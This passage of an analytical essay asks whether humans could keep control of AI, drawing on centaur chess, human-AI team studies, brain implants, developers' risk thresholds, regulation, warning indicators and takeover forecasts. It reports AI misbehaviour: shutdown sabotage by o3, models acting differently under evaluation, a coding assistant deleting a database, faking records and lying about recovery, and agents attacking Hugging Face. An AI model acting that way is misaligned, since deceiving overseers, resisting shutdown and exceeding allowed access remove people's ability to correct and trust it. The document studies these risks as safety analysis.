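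Freestyle players' lead over computers alone may have been smaller than its reputation suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study from 2013, used a newer program to judge 850 performances by freestyle players and about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched the newer program's, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors.

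The teams lost their advantage gradually. The economist Tyler Cowen thought a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone in 2008, but that this was becoming less true by 2013, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. So people remained useful for between ten and twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion.

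Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use programs, shows more closely what people added. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to beat opponents who had similar software. In one game, the programs recommended castling, which would have put him a pawn ahead in an endgame that neither side could win. He found a rook move that led to an endgame he could win, too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. Edwards later became the 32nd world champion, but he writes that programs based on neural networks have since made it very hard to win at all, and one of his wins in the final came from a clerical error.

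The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of the games in the 28th final were draws. In the 33rd, which finished in August 2025 with ten people sharing the title, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games counted as wins only because one of the players had died.

These finals don't compare human-computer teams with computers alone, since every player uses a computer. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a person may have nothing left to add. Still, no player's own ideas decided a game in the 33rd final.

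People in centaur teams often let the programs pick the moves and chose which program to follow when several disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that a program can now make this choice too. It quotes an account of a system that combined up to ten chess AIs and played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

People might still have something to contribute. *Modeling the Centaur* paired Leela, a very strong chess program, with Maia, which imitates human play, and found that in principle such a team has high potential to beat either member playing alone. But the researchers also trained a network to judge which partner had the advantage in a position, and it did this better than an expert. A team could therefore benefit from human moves without a human in charge, and that wouldn't help someone who had merged with AI to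 stay in control.

### Teams of people and AI in experiments

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews 84 groups of chess studies and warns against treating evidence that AI improves a person's play as evidence that the pair plays better than the AI would alone.

Outside chess, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested both claims in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) but did 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. Teams did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

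*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a decision task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. The team did worse than the AI alone because people weren't good at deciding when to trust it and when to trust themselves.

The 2024 analysis gave some reason to hope that newer AI systems would make better partners. Recchia and colleagues note that it found gains in tasks that involved creating content, and no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

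The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and covered only generative AI. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those the teams fell 0.35 short of whichever partner did better alone. That shortfall is larger than the earlier figure of 0.23, but its 95% confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) includes 0.23, so this doesn't show that teams are getting worse. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

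Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to benefit from merging, because dividing the work keeps people and AI separate. The finding is only a correlation, though, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

As an AI gets more accurate, a person working with it has fewer chances to help. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models a human and an AI making yes-or-no decisions, based on factors that include how accurate each is, how much their errors overlap, and how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. If the AI is also right 80% of the time, the person is right in half of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person is right in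 only about one disagreement in 26, and can help the team only by recognising that case and deferring to the AI in most of the others.

The people in these experiments had no brain link to the AI. A link might help if it let them sense how confident the AI was, but people won't learn when to defer to the AI just from having a faster connection.

### Whose goals, and whose software?

A merger could also bring the conflict between humans and AI inside a person. Suppose Ruth's assistant has learned to maximise the time she spends with it. As an app, it can flatter and interrupt her, but she can notice this and delete it. If it took over part of her memory, it could fail to remind her of a friend's invitation, and she might never find out. The closer the merger, the more a misaligned AI could do to her and the harder it would be to remove.

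People would therefore need to know how to align AI before they merged with it. If they knew how, they would have much less to fear from separate AI systems, and so less need to merge for protection. They might still want to merge to remain useful, since gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI is aligned.

Even if an AI part obeyed its owner perfectly, the owner would still depend on its manufacturer. Whoever can update the software might be able to change what the owner notices, remembers or wants, and a company could do this to millions of people at once. A company could also stop supporting the part. The American company Second Sight stopped making its retinal implants in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year, leaving more than 350 people with implants that nobody would repair.

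If one company steered everybody through their implants, humans would still be in control, but not the people with the implants. Laws could let those people run the software on their own hardware and refuse updates, but most would still have to trust somebody else to check the software.

### Would implants arrive in time?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. The reading guide *SRG 4* attributes this conclusion partly to the interfaces' health risks. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A paralysed patient might accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

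Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits without surgery, by using their eyes and hands to work with a computer outside the body. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain has a whole region for interpreting them. Extra data would hardly make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain were upgraded too. But an artificial system that could do the work of almost the whole brain would amount to human-level AI, and its makers wouldn't need to implant it in anyone.

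Twelve years later, the order Bostrom expected looks right. By Russell's account, most AI company heads expect AGI by 2030, while brain implants are still in clinical trials. Bostrom makes a strong argument against the fast link Musk wants. His argument doesn't apply to a merger that needs only a phone, but such a merger leaves people thinking at their present speed.

### Replies to the objections

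The best reply to the speed objection is that people could set the goals and keep a veto, which needn't take a tenth of the work. In the table, a team whose AI is 100 times faster than people loses only 9% of its speed when a person does 0.1% of the work. Many clients would accept that loss to have a person responsible. But if the job would have taken a person 1,000 hours, or about six months, that person has only one hour to say what they want and judge the result. An hour is enough to choose a goal, but may be far too short to tell whether the AI has pursued it honestly. Once the AI is 1,000 times faster than people, even that hour halves the team's speed.

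*Position* (2026), a paper that discusses AI as part of the self, proposes that people and AI regulate the combined system together, instead of people controlling AI only from outside. People would supply judgement and machines computation, "each doing what the other cannot". This could work well as long as there is something only people can do. Chess players once supplied judgement too, until programs became better at it. A merged person's judgement might still be indispensable about what that person wants. An AI system could learn to predict this, but someone who cares about staying in control won't want its predictions to replace their own judgement.

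Another reply is to make people more intelligent before AI overtakes them. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom called this perhaps the most attractive path. He had in mind methods such as genetic engineering, together with better institutions. He didn't think people would keep up with machines this way, because machines have far higher limits. He expected superintelligence to arrive sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science, but he still favored the approach because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

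Even if a perfect genetic technique were available in 2027, a child conceived with it that year would not turn 25 until the early 2050s. Genetic enhancement could therefore protect people only if AI progress were much slower than most company heads expect, or if governments held it back for a generation.

Whole brain emulation is the only reply that removes the speed problem. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them and run a model of all the connections on a computer. If the emulated person also worked 100 times faster, the job in the earlier example would run 100 times as fast, and a rival would gain no speed by leaving the person out. The rival might still gain by editing the emulation, for instance to remove boredom or loyalty to anyone else. An emulated person would also depend on whoever owned the computer, even more than somebody with an implant would.

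Bostrom thought brain emulation required very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He expected early attempts to produce a distorted, roughly human mind. Even before then, he thought, the research would probably help others build brain-inspired AI. Trying to keep humans in control through emulation could therefore produce the kind of system that people wanted protection from.

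### Which threshold would come first?

Bostrom's view of implants suggests that if people lost control of AI, they would do so before merging with it. "Human control" here has its ordinary meaning, because people and AI would still be separate when it ended. People could merge afterward only if the AI systems allowed it, so merging could no longer prevent the loss of control, though it might still be a way to survive.

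Kurzweil, Musk and McConaghy hope that humans will merge with AI before they lose control of it. But Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and brain links only during the 2030s. On his dates, people would have to control human-level AI for years without merging, and if they could do that, they would already have another working way to control it.

If the merger did come first, "human control" would still have a clear meaning as long as people could disconnect the AI part and carry on. After a complete merger, the nearest equivalent would be self-control, meaning that a person's considered judgement governs what they do. People who hadn't merged would face a more serious problem, because they would share the world with a separate, more powerful party. Torres cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's claim that billionaires want to upload their minds to escape a world they are destroying.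 If that is their motive, they have little reason to protect the people who stay behind.

Merging could also be the way people lose control, as Altman's examples of phones and social media unintentionally suggest. The biologist Michael Hochberg accepts that loss, saying in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation, and that a merger with AI would not necessarily be threatening. That stability benefits the new whole, but not necessarily its parts. Mitochondria, for example, have lasted well over a billion years inside cells they cannot leave.

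"Human control" has the least clear meaning when events happen in this order. Suppose Ruth approves everything her AI assistant proposes, and it proposes only what it predicts she will approve. One observer might say that she controls it completely because it never does anything she rejects, while another might say that it controls her because it has shaped what she approves of over the years. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about her brain and the assistant's software. It is clear who is in control only if Ruth would sometimes refuse a proposal and the assistant would then do as she said.

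Finally, people might keep control without merging. Few writers predict this with confidence, but Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion make it more plausible, and Russell wants his barrier to achieve it. Control would then have its ordinary meaning, because people would be separate from AI and able to stop it.

Ordinary chess tournaments have kept a place for human players by banning programs during play. The strongest program would beat every human competitor, but the ban has survived because spectators want to watch people. But patients mostly care whether a diagnosis is right, so once AI made better diagnoses alone than with a doctor's help, hospitals would probably keep the doctor's veto only if the law required it.

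## How would anyone know a threshold is near?

People need some warning before they lose control of AI, whether they hope to merge with it in time or to stop it at a barrier. Several instruments are meant to give that warning. Some rest on measurements, such as how often a model sabotages a script that would shut it down. Others are mostly judgements, even when expressed as a level or a number.

### Developers' own thresholds

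The leading AI companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level, and released it with limits on who could use its full abilities.

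A model that crosses this threshold has some of the skills it would need to take over other people's computers. This is still far from a loss of human control, because the threshold doesn't measure whether the model has any reason to use those skills or could survive a shutdown.

The thresholds for AI research are more relevant to recursive self-improvement, but the companies define them differently:

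- OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a lasting speed-up, in which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months.
- Anthropic's highest research threshold, before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, was two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year.
- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one threshold for models that have sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for models that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

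If progress became three times as fast, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the change was substantial.

A company can measure a speed-up in AI progress only after it has happened. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that progress was five times as fast, the technology would by then have advanced as much as it would have in 20 months at the old pace. To get an earlier answer, companies have to use judgement. Anthropic, for example, has relied partly on surveys of its own staff about whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

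Google DeepMind also has a threshold for loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. This threshold is cautious because the company doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But a model might hide its abilities. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes experiments in which models behaved differently when they inferred that somebody was evaluating them.

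Companies can also change their own thresholds. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set such thresholds and then moved them as competition grew.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The code lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. They must reduce any risk they find unacceptable before going ahead, but they write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

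California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

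Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. "Loss of control" counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify under that heading. A separate heading covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and somebody judges that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

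These rules should make more information available to governments. They don't tell a company at what level of ability it has to stop.

### Seven behaviours to watch for

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list *indicators*, the things an enemy would probably do beforehand, such as massing troops. They then look for *indications*, evidence that the enemy is doing them. For AI, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

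- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to pursue the intended ones
- manipulating vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deceiving people through false statements or omissions
- trying to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations that training did not cover
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

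They found examples of all seven behaviours from 2025 or earlier, so a first sighting can no longer serve as a warning. The frequency and severity of each behaviour are what matter now.

Researchers can measure how often a model sabotages its own shutdown, though the result depends on the test. In Palisade Research's first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In follow-up tests, clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still resisted.

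Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose turning such findings into a warning scale, from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, an emergency in which control mechanisms have failed and harm is widespread. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several products. The description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

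Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' account of a database deletion shows how much judgement it takes to assign a level. A coding assistant deleted the database, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Stix and colleagues class this kind of incident as a deviation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and harm, which is everything on the Level 4 list except widespread incidents. The scheme doesn't make clear whether a case needs every item.

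Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world is at now. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that at the highest levels AI may act too fast for people to respond.

The seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, so they are best suited to detecting active loss of control. A hospital whose doctors could no longer work without AI would trigger none of them if the AI behaved perfectly.

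### A boundary and a clock

To cover that kind of dependence, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) introduces "Silicon Boundaries", modelled on the planetary boundaries that environmental scientists use. Societies need some trust, working institutions, broad participation in the economy and reasonably healthy people. A Silicon Boundary is the point where the scale or nature of AI begins to erode one of these conditions, so that its harms outweigh its benefits. The concept covers nine dimensions, from mental health to financial markets.

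Regulation, digital literacy and strong institutions push the boundaries outwards, and weak institutions bring them closer. This is plausible, but it means that anyone judging how close a boundary was would need to know how much AI a society could cope with, as well as how much it used. The project plans to develop indicators and have experts score them, as part of a three-year programme.

The definition also combines doing more harm than good with passing a tipping point, though AI could do either without the other. For instance, a country might be worse off with AI in its schools but able to remove it over a summer. Or it might be better off with AI running its tax office but have nobody left who could run the office without it.

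The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, combines everything into a single reading. Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could cause significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in 2024. In September 2025 it made its largest single move, from 24 to 20 minutes (IMD, 2025). It moved again in March 2026, to 18 minutes (IMD, 2026), and still showed 18 in early September.

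IMD sets the clock by tracking over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and adding expert opinion. It looks at how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they act, how much they can do in the physical world and how they are regulated. According to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), the veto of a Californian AI safety bill moved the clock towards midnight, while the EU AI Act moved it back.

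IMD sets its clock by judgement, though it collects a lot of data to do so. Its public explanation gives no formula for calculating the time, and the minutes don't correspond to any period in the real world. The clock advanced 11 minutes in its first year and a half and would reach midnight in autumn 2028 at that pace, but nothing about AI makes that date significant. IMD doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI. It likens such predictions to betting on a lottery when nobody is sure that a ticket exists. The clock didn't move in the seven weeks after agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it a poor alarm, although it may be a reasonable summary of how worried its makers are.

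### Warning signs before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that needs less judgement. They check whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, as systems do near a tipping point. In the picture of the ball and the two valleys, the more the ground tilts, the longer the ball takes to roll back after a push. At a tilt of 0.38, just short of the 0.385 at which the first valley disappears, the ball returns about a tenth as fast as on level ground.

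Scientists can detect this without knowing where the tipping point is. Let *x*(*t*) be how far the system is from its normal state at time *t*. In the simplest model,

*x*(*t* + 1) = λ*x*(*t*) + noise

where λ is the share of a disturbance that is still there one step later. A tipping point is near when λ approaches 1.

Fluctuations then grow, because old disturbances linger while new ones arrive. The variance, which measures the size of the fluctuations, is multiplied by λ² at each step and increased by the variance of the noise. It settles when the two effects balance, at

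variance = variance of the noise ÷ (1 − λ²)

| λ | Steps until half a disturbance is gone | Variance compared with the noise | Independent readings that 100 readings are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times | 60 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times | 1 |

In a 2011 study, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a small lake in Michigan. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, until bass replaced small fish as the dominant group in the lake's food web. They took frequent measurements, compared them with those from a nearby lake they left alone, and found warning signs more than a year before the change was complete.

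The method needs a long series of measurements because, near a tipping point, each reading is much like the one before and adds little information. At λ = 0.99, a hundred readings give about as much information about the variance as one independent reading would (last column of the table). Conditions also have to change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Otherwise scientists can't tell whether the system is recovering slowly or moving toward a new normal state.

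Researchers have no long, consistent record of AI and no second world without AI to compare with this one. Companies release only a few leading models a year, and they replace their tests once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's published figures for the share of its research that AI does go back only to early 2026 and have risen steeply since. Suppose researchers had a reliable weekly measure of human control and λ were 0.99, meaning that 99% of a disturbance remained after a week. The disturbance would take 69 weeks to shrink by half, and by then companies would have replaced the models several times.

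Even with perfect data, the method would miss some dangers. It works when a system loses stability gradually, but a single software release can change things overnight, as Astra did for chain-of-thought monitoring. Nor would there be growing fluctuations if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario.

The same idea might work better on a smaller scale, where people can create the disturbance themselves. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic AI for a day every few months and measure how long its doctors took to get back to their normal speed and accuracy. If recovery took two hours one year and six the next, the hospital would know that it was becoming more dependent on the AI, though the measurement would apply only to that hospital.

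### What the forecasters said

The most widely quoted warnings for the world as a whole are forecasts by individuals. Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 but speaks for himself. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript published by Christiano and Wiblin, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. He says anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

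A week later, Paul Christiano put the danger at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

Press reports made these statements sound more definite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano correctly, but the headline presents a comparison as an estimate. Christiano also told his audience that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, adds "in the next three years", a time limit Christiano did not give for that figure. Wells also writes in the subheading that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano claimed that an AI accident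 is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even if the chance of such a death were well below half.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports, citing Gizmodo, that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. It is hard to tell from these figures how far he has changed his mind, but 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

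However, he has become more worried about the speed of AI progress. According to Infobae, in two months he raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, though he cautioned that the data are poor. He cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and complete about 40% now. He also thinks AI achieved more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said in his second lecture that he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

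In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. IMD reports his estimate as 10%, and only without strict regulation. More recently, Common Dreams quoted him warning that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. This is a different kind of forecast because it sets a deadline for one institution.

Two heads of AI work at large companies issued warnings without giving a probability. Amodei lists "the risk of losing control of AI systems" alongside misuse and economic disruption in his September essay, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence". Common Dreams calls this a warning about a technological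 point of no return, but that phrase is not in the words it quotes from him.

The table compares the forecasts that have numbers. Evan Hubinger is a researcher at Anthropic. The 2023 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered 2,778 AI researchers. The 2022 figures are from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

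| Forecaster | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | "more like" 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
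| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. People could lose control permanently and survive, so a forecast of takeover should be higher than a forecast of extinction for the same period. But the last two rows are forecasts of the same event, and they differ by a factor of eight even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several tests, which is a reason to give less weight to the lowest figures, though it doesn't show what the right figures are.

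The wording of a question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a separate sample of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing the same outcome in any way. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these answers reflect what the question brought to mind.

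### Do the forecasters know more than anyone else?

In September 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, argued that the people making such forecasts have no special knowledge of what will happen. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had explained the problem with the numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. People estimating the chance of human extinction by AI have no earlier cases and no comparable theory to work from, so their estimates are only opinions.

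Christiano largely agrees. He told his audience in Toronto that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable events, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

A forecaster's record is little help in judging their forecasts of rare events. Suppose an observer thinks Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be right. If a year passes without a takeover, that result had a 90% chance under Christiano's forecast and a 99% chance under the sceptic's, so the observer should now favour the sceptic by only 52% to 48%. At those yearly risks, it would take about 23 uneventful years to make the sceptic nine times as credible as Christiano, and Christiano's forecast is about a period in which the technology will be changing every few months.

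Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that policy shouldn't depend on whether the figure is 4% or 10%. But their argument applies equally to a confident forecast of 0.1%. A government that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable is acting as if the risk were small, with no better evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would be useful whatever the risk, such as making society more resilient. This works for inexpensive measures like incident reporting, but it doesn't settle whether to pause AI development, which would clearly be worthwhile if the risk were 10% but not worth the large economic cost if it were tiny.

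People inside AI companies can see how much research their systems do and how often those systems misbehave, and outsiders mostly can't. So the claim that forecasters have no special knowledge is also too strong if it includes knowledge of the present. Insiders can't see the future, but they could notice a change months before outsiders do. Christiano complains that the companies hold the most important information. According to Infobae, he said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on the pace of progress and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.
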